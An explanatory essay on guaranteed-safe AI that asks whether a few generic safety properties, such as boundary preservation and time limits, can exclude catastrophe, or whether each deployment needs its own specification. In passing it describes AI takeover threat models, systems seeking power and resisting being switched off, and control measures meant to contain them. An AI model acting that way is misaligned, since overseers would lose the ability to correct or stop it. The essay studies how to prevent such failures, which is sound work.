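# Whether a few generic safety properties can cover the space of AI catastrophes

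## What the question asks and the framework behind it

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers try to prove mathematically that an AI system will keep its effects on the world within limits that people set beforehand. The name comes from a 2024 paper by David "davidad" Dalrymple, then a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their framework has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs will affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

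One open question is how much the specification must include. Some researchers hope that a few general prohibitions, the same for a power grid as for a laboratory robot, would be enough to rule out catastrophe, but others doubt it.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of an ARIA research programme, Dalrymple (2024) bases the case for seeking proofs on the weakness of testing. An evaluation puts a finite set of questions to a model and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can. Either method can uncover a danger, but finding none gives little assurance, because people will later use the model in ways no tester tried. A proof could cover an infinite family of starting conditions at once.

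### World model, specification and verifier in a small case

Suppose an AI system runs the pump that fills a town's water tank, which holds 100 cubic metres. Each hour the AI adds an amount p, which it chooses between 0 and 20, and the town draws off an amount d, which could be anything from 5 to 15. If the level is h now, it will be h + p − d in an hour. The world model is this equation together with the ranges for p and d.

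The safety specification is that the level stays between 10 and 100, so that the tank neither runs dry nor overflows.

The verifier must now show that no demand within the range can break the specification. The worst case for running dry is a demand of 15, so the pump must add at least 25 − h. The worst case for overflowing is a demand of 5, so the pump can add at most 105 − h. If the verifier shows that the AI's choice lies between those two numbers for every level from 10 to 100, then each acceptable level leads to another, and a tank that starts in that range stays in it as long as the world model holds. The proof does not depend on why the AI chooses those amounts.

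When the verifier can't prove that the specification will always hold, it can give an upper bound on the chance of breaking it. If the town's demand has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falling outside the range in any given hour, the chance of breaking the specification within a year of 8,760 hours is at most 8,760 in a million, or a little under 0.9 per cent.

This specification concerns the water in the tank, so it is meaningless without a world model that connects the AI's outputs to the water. Dalrymple notes that a specification about inputs and outputs alone can express some useful properties, such as robustness to inputs altered by an adversary, but not physical safety. The guarantee holds only while the model is right, so the proof would not cover an hour in which a burst main drained 40 cubic metres. Nora Ammann therefore includes run-time monitoring, which compares incoming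 observations with the model, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 rewrite of the programme's thesis that keeps the old title. For some applications she envisages a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour.

Of the three components, verification has advanced fastest, at least for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Software is easier to verify, though, because the rules by which a processor executes code are already a precise world model. Models of messier environments are less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which agents learn a simplified model of their surroundings with a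 measurable error, but it presents the full combination of learning and verification as a vision for the next generation of agents.

Specification has the least established practice behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists specifying the desired behaviour as a separate research area from designing a system that meets the specification and verifying that it does. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intent into something a machine can check has not yet become a recognizable engineering discipline.

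ARIA's programme has followed the same shift. As ARIA explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI systems for the work because general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. It also moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann argues that as proofs get larger and easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those carefully.

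### Generic, bespoke and conservative properties

The water tank's specification is incomplete, because a tank filled with sewage to the right level would satisfy it. This omission is harmless if the AI can only set the speed of a pump that draws on clean water, but it could kill people if the AI also controls the valves at a treatment works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

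A rule about the tank's water level is a bespoke property, meaning a safety property written for one deployment in the terms of its domain. Its author can study the pump, see what could go wrong and leave out everything else. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends such rules for commercial AI agents in risk-averse fields, enforced wherever possible by symbolic checks rather than a second model's judgement.

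A generic property, by contrast, makes no reference to a particular task or domain. Its author states it once and applies it to every deployment, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. So the author cannot excuse an omission by pointing to the limits of a pump. The usual candidates are these:

- Boundary preservation: the system influences people only through the normal traffic across their boundaries, a boundary being the set of variables in a causal model that separates a person from the environment.
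- Reversibility: people can later undo whatever the system has changed.
- Resource limits: the system uses no more than a fixed amount of energy, money, material or computing power.
- Time limits: the system acts, or pursues its objective, only up to a fixed date.
- Communication limits: the system passes information to the outside only through certain channels and in certain forms.

Most of these are conservative properties, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. For example, a rule that the tank's level must stay between 30 and 80 prevents it from running dry or overflowing, but also forbids a harmless level of 20. People who write generic properties have particular reason to accept such restrictions. They don't know the deployment, so they can't tell harmless exceptions from harmful ones and have to leave a margin. Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture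 for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), set out to find a formal property that "conservatively implies that some of the most important bad things are limited".

### What counts as a catastrophe

Authors set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at different levels. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses an argument about the destruction of humanity. *AI Neorealism* (Dalrymple, 2022) covers a broader set of catastrophes, those "from which Earth-originating life could never recover". These include a permanent takeover of the world by an AI system, or by people using one, and an "economic squeeze", in which AI systems acquire nearly all means of production through transactions that are individually innocent. Humanity could survive a squeeze but permanently lose most of its influence over the future. A lower threshold, set at mass death, would also include a war or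 an engineered pandemic that kills many millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild.

Whether a list of safety properties is enough depends on how catastrophe is defined. A list that prevents every sudden killing might not prevent a squeeze, so it could be enough if catastrophe means mass death but not if it means permanent loss of human control.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also objects to putting the line so high. It accuses AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using speculative "existential" risks to displace the risk thresholds of traditional safety engineering, lowering standards for military uses of AI. The objection is about who sets the tolerances and for whose benefit. It is a reason not to treat a proof that a system avoids the very worst outcomes as a full account of safety, since a system could pass and still kill more people than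 any aviation regulator would accept, but it is not an argument against seeking such a proof.

### The coverage claim and its two tests

Call the properties on a list P1, P2 and so on up to Pk. The coverage claim is then an implication:

P1 and P2 and ... and Pk together imply no catastrophe, with high probability, relative to the world model.

Put more exactly, let M be the world model and ε a small number, the risk that people are prepared to accept. The claim is that for every AI system satisfying P1 to Pk in M, the probability in M that the system causes a catastrophe is at most ε. In Dalrymple's version M is a whole set of models, because nobody knows the right probabilities for everything, and the bound has to hold in each of them. (The town's demand for water, anywhere from 5 to 15 with no probabilities attached, is a simple case of the same device.)

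The word "causes" needs a baseline, since wars and pandemics can happen without AI. Ammann describes one kind of specification that provides this baseline by limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. Someone also has to choose ε, which is partly a political decision and still unsettled. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reviews the gaps in AI regulation under ten headings, the first of which is defining the harms and the acceptable risks.

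The verifier can prove that a system satisfies P1 to Pk. A formal proof that P1 to Pk exclude catastrophe would also need a definition of catastrophe in the variables of the world model, and anyone who had that definition could drop the list and make "no catastrophe" the entire specification. A list is attractive because each property on it should be easier to define than catastrophe. People must then judge whether the properties exclude catastrophe, and davidad asks only that they be "reasonably confident".

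A useful list of safety properties must be both sufficient and feasible. It is sufficient if systems that have all the properties on it do not cause catastrophes. It is feasible if developers can build a system that has those properties and still does the work people want.

Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. Suppose the list has one item, "the system never acts". A system that never acts causes no catastrophe, so the coverage claim is true, but the list is worthless because the system it allows is useless. With the pump permanently off, even a full tank falls to the minimum level within 18 hours, so the town is no better off than it would be without the AI. Critics of strict specifications call this failure paralysis.

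A list can also be infeasible in a less obvious way. Suppose the tank's owners require a level between 50 and 55. A system that managed this would keep the town safe, but none can guarantee it, because the hourly demand varies by 10 cubic metres and the permitted band is only 5 wide. Adding properties to a list can only shrink the set of systems that satisfy it, which makes sufficiency easier to achieve and feasibility harder. Dropping properties does the reverse. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis, in the 2022 post, is that some set of features that humans can understand is both sufficient and feasible.

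### Where a short list sits on the ladder of specifications

The 2024 paper ranks safety specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide if developers could write it and build a system that met it. (Verifiers have a separate scale, and Dalrymple places some of the methods his programme hoped to explore at levels 7 to 9 of that scale.) At level 0 there is no specification. At level 3 people write the specification by hand and it covers a limited set of properties, as with the rule about the water level. A level 7 specification would capture everything humans might want, in every context. Nobody knows how to write one, and in *AI Neorealism* Dalrymple argues that building an AI aligned with "all that is good and beautiful" is not the top-level problem and is probably not on the critical path.

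A short generic list would fall somewhere between levels 3 and 7. People would write it by hand, as at level 3, and it might be no longer than the specification for a single machine, but it is meant to exclude catastrophe in every deployment. It falls well short of level 7 because it leaves out nearly everything that people value beyond not being destroyed or subjugated. Much of the disagreement is over whether anything workable exists between those levels.

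One position is that a short list of generic properties, the same for every deployment, can rule out catastrophe and still leave a useful system. Another is that each deployment needs its own properties. This fits the "gatekeeper" in Dalrymple's later programme, an AI that holds an autonomous agent to guardrails agreed "for a given application". The most pessimistic position is that no written list can be complete enough to secure humanity's survival. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* takes this view of any finitely specified set of rules.

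## The case that a short list of properties is enough

The most exact statement of the short-list position is Dalrymple's 2022 deontic ("concerning duties and prohibitions") sufficiency hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world model has a human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories, with values in (−∞, 0], that meets two conditions. First, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable if all the features are near 0. Second, bringing them all to 0 is feasible with high probability, using technologies within the reach of science.

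### The hypothesis clause by clause

A trajectory is a complete history within the world model, including both the system's actions and the states of the world. A finite trajectory ends at a set date. Judging the whole trajectory matters because a rule about only the water tank's level on Sunday night would allow a system to flood the town on Wednesday and clean up afterwards. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple makes the general point that if the specification scores only end states, the ends may always justify the means.

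A feature is a rule that gives each trajectory a number. For the tank, it could be minus the furthest the level strayed, in cubic metres, outside the range from 10 to 100. A week in which the level fell as low as 7 would score −3. Any week within the limits scores 0, which is the maximum. Because of this ceiling, a system cannot offset a violation of one property with a surplus on another, and it gains nothing by optimizing further once every feature is at 0.

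People have to audit the features, so they must be able to understand them. Dalrymple hopes that people can check the specification and leave a superhuman system's plans to the verifier, since requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints. He doesn't expect anyone to be able to follow the plans themselves.

"Existential safety" sets the threshold at unrecoverable catastrophes. Dalrymple's footnote to the remaining clause, on feasibility, changes the list's purpose after a fixed initial period. During that period, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, the features would score only the system's own counterfactual impact, so the list would be a set of prohibitions on that AI. After that, it seems, they would score what happens in the world whoever causes it, so the AI would also have to protect against harm caused by others.

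### The gap between survival and everything people value

Dalrymple's reason for expecting such a list to exist is that it has a great deal of room to fit into. He looks for a property Q that satisfies

all principles that humanity's extrapolated volition would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Extrapolated volition is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. A world that honoured all of its principles would satisfy Q, and in any world that satisfies Q, the AI has not killed everyone. Q only has to be some natural concept in what Dalrymple calls the "vast moral gulf" between these two conditions, not the whole of ethics. People who disagree about most moral questions could still agree on it. Dalrymple also points to law, where increasingly formal bright lines around definitely bad acts seem to have greatly reduced bad things overall, even though no legal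 code is a theory of the good.

However, a property can lie in the gap and still be inadequate. "Don't kill more than half of humanity" is one example, because an AI could obey it and enslave the survivors. Q must also exclude permanent subjugation. The size of the gap is therefore a reason to look for Q, but it isn't evidence that any particular candidate works.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, compares a successful Q to a limit on sound level. A person can be confident that their hearing is safe below 80 decibels without understanding anything about music, including which music is worth hearing. The limit is conservative, since it would forbid some loud concerts that do no lasting damage.

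A decibel limit works because noise damages hearing through one measurable quantity, sound pressure, but the limit doesn't protect against any other harm. For a list of properties to cover AI catastrophes, there would need to be a quantity that relates to harm in general as sound pressure relates to hearing damage.

### Why boundaries are the main candidate

Boundaries are attractive because anything outside a person that harms them must at some point affect their inside. A bullet, a virus and an electrode in the brain have little in common physically, but each affects the inside by a route other than ordinary perception. A specification that blocks all such routes does not have to list each weapon separately. Kolly and Segerie report that, by this reasoning, a system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops within the boundary.

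The concept also applies at many scales. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects examples from the mathematician Andrew Critch, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border. It also gives Dalrymple's reasons for preferring boundaries to the usual alternatives. He wrote in January 2023 that defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings is "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values, and he thought it less unnatural than corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

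Critch argues that a boundary can be defined without reference to anyone's preferences. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he suggests that different kinds of agent will tend to converge on respecting boundaries, because causation and information mean the same thing to all of them, while their tastes differ. He calls this speculation but thinks there is a theorem to be found. He cites the Belmont Report, the American ethical code for research on human subjects, as a human precedent. He sees science as already a kind of superhuman intelligence, which the code requires to respect the autonomy of the people it studies.

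### Critch's definition

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. He splits each state into four parts that together account for everything:

- V, the inside of the living system, which he calls its viscera;
- A, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls and which carries the system's actions;
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls and which carries its perceptions;
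- E, the environment.

In a perfect boundary, the inside (V) and the environment (E) affect each other only through the two parts of the boundary, A and P. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Critch adds that A carries influence outward and P carries it inward, and he requires the inside and the boundary together to make decisions that preserve this arrangement. A rock has a surface but makes no such decisions.

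Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks. Write V′, A′, P′ and E′ for the four parts one time step later. Then for each step

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information. The first line measures, in bits, how much the environment's present state reveals about the system's next inside and next action to someone who already knows the system's present inside, actions and perceptions. The second line measures the leak from the system's inside to the environment, as when a scanner reads a person's unexpressed thoughts. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's post, defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

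### A toy model with four bits

Suppose every hour Alice either goes out (1) or stays home (0). V is her intention, A is what she does, P is the message she has just read, and E is a signal that an AI picks by tossing a fair coin. She always acts on her last intention, so A′ = V.

In the ordinary case, the AI sends its signal as a text message, and Alice intends whatever her last message advised. So P′ = E and V′ = P. Someone who knows V, A and P can already work out V′ and A′ exactly. Learning E adds no information about either, so infiltration is 0 bits.

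Now suppose the AI sends its signal to an implant in Alice's brain, so that V′ = E. Her messages come from a friend who tosses a separate coin. V, A and P contain no information about the AI's signal, so someone who knows only these three has an even chance of guessing her next intention. Also knowing E removes all the uncertainty, so infiltration is 1 bit.

Alice obeys the AI completely in both cases, although it takes a little longer with text messages. Infiltration measures the route an influence takes, not its strength, so persuasion needs separate treatment.

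Critch combines the hourly figures into a single number but leaves open whether to use an average, an average that discounts later hours, or the maximum. If the AI takes over the implant for one hour in a year, the average is about 0.0001 bits but the maximum is 1 bit. A single violation can kill, so a specification meant to exclude catastrophe would have to use the maximum or something close to it.

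The measure also misses a perfectly steady violation, because mutual information depends on how often things vary in the histories under consideration. If the AI sets the implant to 1 every hour, E never varies and infiltration falls to 0 bits, even though Alice's intentions still come from outside.

### Dalrymple's version

Dalrymple's definition, given in an early 2024 reply to Chris Lakin's essay *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, avoids this problem. The definition starts from an abstract model in which the outside affects a person only through the normal channels. It compares this model's predictions with those of the best model that uses the same variables but allows influences to cross the boundary in any way. A system violates the boundary if its action makes the first model do worse in this comparison than it otherwise would have.

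For Alice, the abstract model predicts that her next intention will match her last message. Without the implant, this prediction is always correct. When the AI holds the implant at 1, the prediction is wrong whenever the friend's message was 0, while a model with a direct arrow from E to V makes no mistakes. The AI's action is a violation because it raises the abstract model's error rate from zero to one half.

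Comparing the abstract model with the better one keeps ordinary human unpredictability from counting as a violation. If Alice ignores her messages on a whim, both models fail equally to predict it. Speech normally doesn't count either, because the abstract model includes hearing as a channel, but a sound loud enough to injure her does.

A good definition must also allow for consent. Otherwise, anyone enforcing it would stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient who asked for the operation. Critch's example is two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He counts this as a crossing but not a violation, because each cell's own decision process let the other in. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (February 2024), Dalrymple said that Critch's "boundary protocols", rules by which agents agree to such crossings, would be strictly better than his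 own version if they worked, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

Other researchers have found gaps in the formalism. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agents, called Critch's post his favourite reading on the forum LessWrong in a year, but he thought it unrealistic to sort every part of a boundary into active or passive, and he objected to how the model handles time. Dalrymple agrees that its single global clock is "clearly inadequate" and would replace it with an ordering of which events can cause which. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski argues that a region fixed in advance can't account for movement. If a grasshopper may or may not jump, any such region must either include some empty air or miss some of the grasshopper. Several researchers disagree with him. These are problems in locating a person within a model,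 and someone has to solve them before anyone can verify a property about people's boundaries.

### The rest of the package

Dalrymple never proposed to rely on boundaries alone. In the February 2024 dialogue, Lakin suggested that protecting boundaries would not be enough for all of safety, and Dalrymple agreed. He said he aimed to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation.

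The most obvious omission from the list is what people need from their surroundings. A system could leave every boundary alone while the air became unbreathable, so Dalrymple adds a few constructive goals, such as clean water, food and a hospitable atmosphere. In 2022 he suggested that, as a minimum, everyone should have enough resources to maintain their previous standard of living. These additions are short, and they rest more on human biology and ordinary decency than on any contested theory of value. But they make sense only for a system with very wide powers. A system that controls a town's pump, for example, wouldn't be required to feed the population. The list was meant for one powerful AI, or a coordinated group of them, acting under international agreement, so whether it would work as a rule for every commercial deployment is a separate question.

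Dalrymple also wants limits on the system itself. In his plan, which he called the Open Agency Architecture, a high-level policy (a trained program that chooses what to do overall) writes specifications for narrower agents that carry out particular tasks. Kolly and Segerie describe six ways to bound these systems.

| What the bound applies to | How it works |
|---|---|
| Time | The high-level policy runs for perhaps a week and a narrow agent for perhaps a minute. Rewards turn negative for an agent that does not stop when its time is up. |
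| Space | The agent works within one subsystem of its surroundings. |
| Role | The agent works at one level of abstraction. |
| Complexity | The agent leaves detailed perception and movement to agents with smaller roles. |
| Influence | Several policies have to agree before anything happens, much as aircraft carry triple-redundant controls. |
| Ambition | The agent respects the boundaries of entities that already exist. |

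The time limit takes the place of an off switch. A system pursuing a goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It has less reason to resist a timer that is part of its task, and people can change course when the period ends. A short time limit also makes accumulating power less worthwhile, because the power would have to be useful within the week.

Two further provisions in Dalrymple's 2023 list deal with power-seeking more directly. The first caps the score at a reasonable probability of success, for example 98 per cent. Without a cap, the pump's controller could always make a dry tank slightly less likely by taking over more of its surroundings, such as another reservoir, the power station or the town council. The second penalises moving the world away from the course it would have taken had no powerful AI acted. However, the surest way to keep the world on that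 course may be to control everyone in it. Dalrymple therefore proposes that the world model treat human behaviour as deeply uncertain, with no fixed probabilities, so that leaving people alone becomes the most effective way to limit the worst-case divergence. This part of the proposal remains a sketch, and commenters asked how "divergence" could be defined so that a system could still do its work, given that any action has unpredictable effects.

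The properties need to ensure safety for only a short time. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple is optimistic about finding properties that would do so for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. A risk of one in 10,000 per week adds up to about 0.1 per cent over ten weeks but about 14 per cent over thirty years. Gaps in the list also matter less over a short period, because some harms take years to develop and people have less time to get into situations that nobody considered when writing the list. Kolly and Segerie warn, however, that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, since the system would have great influence throughout.

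The strongest version of the position therefore combines a property that covers many kinds of attack at once, a few guarantees of what people need to live, several independent limits on the system, and an early expiry date. Under the plan, language models would also search for situations in which the system satisfies every property and people are still unhappy, to find properties missing from the list. The coverage claim would fail only if a catastrophe could happen before the expiry date despite all these measures.

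### The night watchman

A more recent proposal, Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), reaches a similar list from a different starting point. Neyman assumes that people already know how to align an artificial superintelligence (ASI) and asks what they should do with it. He proposes that a leading country or coalition build an ASI with the narrow job of keeping the peace. The idea borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing else. Neyman learned only after writing the proposal that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, had discussed a very similar idea in 2022 under nearly the same name.

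The night watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave individual murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. It would watch the world no more closely than this job required. It would also prevent rival ASIs that might overpower it, and resist unauthorised changes to its own aims. Finally, it would block premature claims to outer space and other kinds of permanent lock-in, as well as underhanded negotiating tactics such as extortion.

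Neyman gives three reasons for keeping the remit so small. Rival powers such as the United States and China could accept it, it would protect humanity through a dangerous period, and it would settle very little about the long-term future. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. Dalrymple's short expiry date has a similar purpose, since both men want to postpone the hard questions about what the world should become until people are better able to answer them.

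Neyman's version is weaker evidence for the coverage claim than it may seem. He assumes that alignment works, so his list doesn't have to hold up against a system looking for loopholes. He states the duties in ordinary language and expects disputes about what they mean, which he suggests settling through something like a court, or by instructing the ASI to simulate the agreement a chosen panel would reach. That may be a sensible way to govern, but a verifier needs a specification whose meaning is already fixed. One commenter also noted that propaganda and a gradual loss of human influence could continue under the night watchman's protection.

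### What Critch and Dalrymple have said since

Critch has continued to develop the idea that very different minds can easily agree on some norms. He has said that "not stealing" was the nearest English phrase he could find for not taking things out of someone else's boundary, and that few people followed his argument that such a norm would be widely agreeable. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) is his attempt to set out the reasoning. He imagines a game in which a very diverse population of intelligent beings must all give the same answer to a moral question without conferring. An act is good in this sense if they would converge on calling it good. The essay is relevant to how natural a property such as Q might be, but it doesn't give a specification that a verifier could use.

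Dalrymple's views have changed more. In *Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with Gabriel Alfour about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, he says that making a system behave as a good agent now looks "much much easier" than he had thought. He believes a model gains strategic ability most efficiently by learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026) traces this view to his earliest comments on LessWrong, in which he dismissed worries about AI because he thought minds were naturally drawn towards valuing something like sophistication. He later retracted those comments and is now tempted to reinstate them.

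This reduces the need for a short list more than it affects the list's chances of being sufficient. In 2022 Dalrymple wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the system they constrained was hostile. If capable systems tend to be good, fewer of them will test the prohibitions. Alfour disagrees that capable systems tend to be good. He argues that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered a natural abstraction of goodness, and that human morality fails badly outside familiar situations. In his view, the best people can do so far is reason within very narrow domains close to their regular experience.

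## The case that each deployment needs its own properties

Safety engineers already work within narrow domains, as Alfour recommends, though their reason has little to do with moral philosophy. They treat safety as a relation between a system and its surroundings. A kitchen knife is dangerous in a toddler's hand but harmless in a drawer, and nobody could discover this by studying the knife. Engineers therefore settle where a system will work, then look for ways it could do harm there, and only then write safety properties to prevent that harm.

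### Hazards come from the context

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies this method to AI. It begins by distinguishing system requirements from safety requirements, which Heidy Khlaaf thinks AI researchers confuse. A system requirement states what people want a system to do, and she regards "value alignment" as one of these. A safety requirement limits the harm a system could do even while it does exactly what people want. For example, a system requirement for a self-driving car may be that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement uses a threshold that makes sense only for driving. The car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

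To find such requirements, engineers describe the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. The term comes from self-driving cars, where approval for a motorway in clear weather does not extend to city streets or a snowstorm. Khlaaf applies it to AI in general. Her descriptions cover the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where trouble could start, the groups who might suffer most and the assets at stake. Assessors then look for hazards and rate each by its severity and probability. If a company offers one general model for many uses, Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design of aircraft rather than a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

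Khlaaf argues mainly that without a domain, an auditor can't say how likely or severe a harm would be. Dalrymple's short list avoids some of this difficulty by forbidding whole classes of effect without first estimating how often each would do harm. Khlaaf's method also needs failure probabilities, which she says nobody yet knows how to determine for AI systems. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

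In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) reach a similar position from formal verification. A self-driving car has a component that recognises pedestrians in camera images, and it is hard to see how anyone could define in logic what a pedestrian looks like. They propose leaving that component without an exact specification and specifying how the whole car must behave instead. For example, the car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving.

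This rule works because a car should not touch anything. It does not mention roads or traffic, so it sounds almost generic, but a robot that lifts patients out of bed would break it on every shift.

A rule that a self-driving car must keep a safe distance from people is easier to state than to check. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recounts how an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A distance rule protects only people whose positions and movements the car represents correctly.

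### Three specifications with little in common

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, introduced guaranteed-safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They agree that the appropriate specification "depends on the application domain and context", and cite Khlaaf in support. Their worked examples show how much specifications can differ.

| Deployment | Specification | What the world model describes |
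|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from the language C into Rust | The new program behaves like the old one and has none of the named classes of security flaw. | The inputs the program can receive, and what an attacker can do |
| Driving a car | The car follows a "rulebook" in which some rules outrank others. A smaller set applies outside the planned conditions. | Other road users, the road, the weather, and people's preferences |
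| Running a data centre | The AI allocates computing power according to contracts and legal caps, and the centre resists and detects break-ins. | The separation between customers, the allocation of resources, and the secured hardware |

Security matters in the first and third examples, but in the first it means the absence of certain flaws, while in the third it includes noticing an attack. The driving rules and the data centre's rules both include legal duties, but under different laws. The cap on computing power comes closest to a generic property because it resembles a resource limit, although it seems to restrict the data centre's customers more than the AI.

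The translation example also shows that a specification written for one deployment can miss a danger just outside it. Suppose the old program sets radiation doses in a hospital and contains an arithmetic error. A faithful translation must reproduce the error, unless the error belongs to one of the named classes of security flaw. The translator would meet its specification, but the translated program could still give a patient a fatal dose. To prevent this, whoever wrote the specification would have needed to know where the program would run.

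The paper's examples become less specific in more open settings. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is close to a generic property and leaves "harm" undefined. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that general-purpose assistants may need broad definitions of harm. A chatbot that never gave harmful advice would need a world model detailed enough to predict what happens when people follow its advice. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. The paper therefore makes a good case for bespoke properties in closed domains, but a much weaker one in open domains.

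### Ammann's defence and its limits

In 2025 Ammann, another co-author, answered critics who doubted that anyone could write good enough safety specifications. She replied that a specification does not have to capture human preferences. For each deployment, people define the states the system must never enter and, separately, what it should achieve. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. The town's pump might have to reach a level of 60 by six in the morning while avoiding any level below 10 or above 100. The town can change the target without debating the limits again.

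Each application would be narrow, but Ammann expects the workflow to be general, so the same tools and procedures could produce verified systems for many settings. AI assistants would help experts write the models and specifications.

She says the approach suits fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It suits problems less well when the outcome depends on particular individuals' decisions, and she does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots. The approach is meant to contain a powerful AI while still getting useful work out of it, rather than to give it good goals. It applies only up to a certain level of ability, and she excludes systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

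Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, finds the case for the approach frustrating. He says advocates talk about well-understood closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI in general when they discuss importance. Ammann replies that narrow applications can still matter a great deal, because running critical infrastructure on verified software would make it harder for a hostile person or a rogue AI to cause havoc.

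That is a sensible reason to build such systems, but it supports a different claim from Dalrymple's. He meant his list to restrain the dangerous AI itself. In Ammann's example, the verified systems are the ones a dangerous AI would attack, and the attacker might not be bound by any specification. A verified grid controller closes one route to catastrophe for any attacker, but even many such controllers would not show that the attacker has no other route.

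### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA to order, and a few possible orders could help someone cause an epidemic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that accepts an order only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. Its world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can build such a model in the near term. A sequence can do harm in many ways, and he thinks that precisely predicting the effects of just one, a new virus, would require physically simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.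 Simulating all of them for one year would be nearly a billion billion times as much work, even if human cells were that simple and never interacted. Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann replies that Dickson is asking for precision when safety needs only a conservative test. A model might well need to cover the whole body to predict how ill a virus would make someone, but it can show that the virus can't infect people by showing that nothing it carries could get it into a human cell. Wrongly rejecting a harmless sequence isn't dangerous. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells, and Ammann accepts this. She would then develop countermeasures for the sequences that the test flags and refuse any that have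 none.

Her reply answers the argument about simulating a body, but some of Dickson's objection remains. The test is safe only if it never wrongly declares entry impossible, so someone must still build a model of these interactions that errs only on the side of caution. Ammann presents her scheme as an illustration and says it is too hard for current capabilities. It also addresses only infection in people, so a poison or a crop disease would need its own test.

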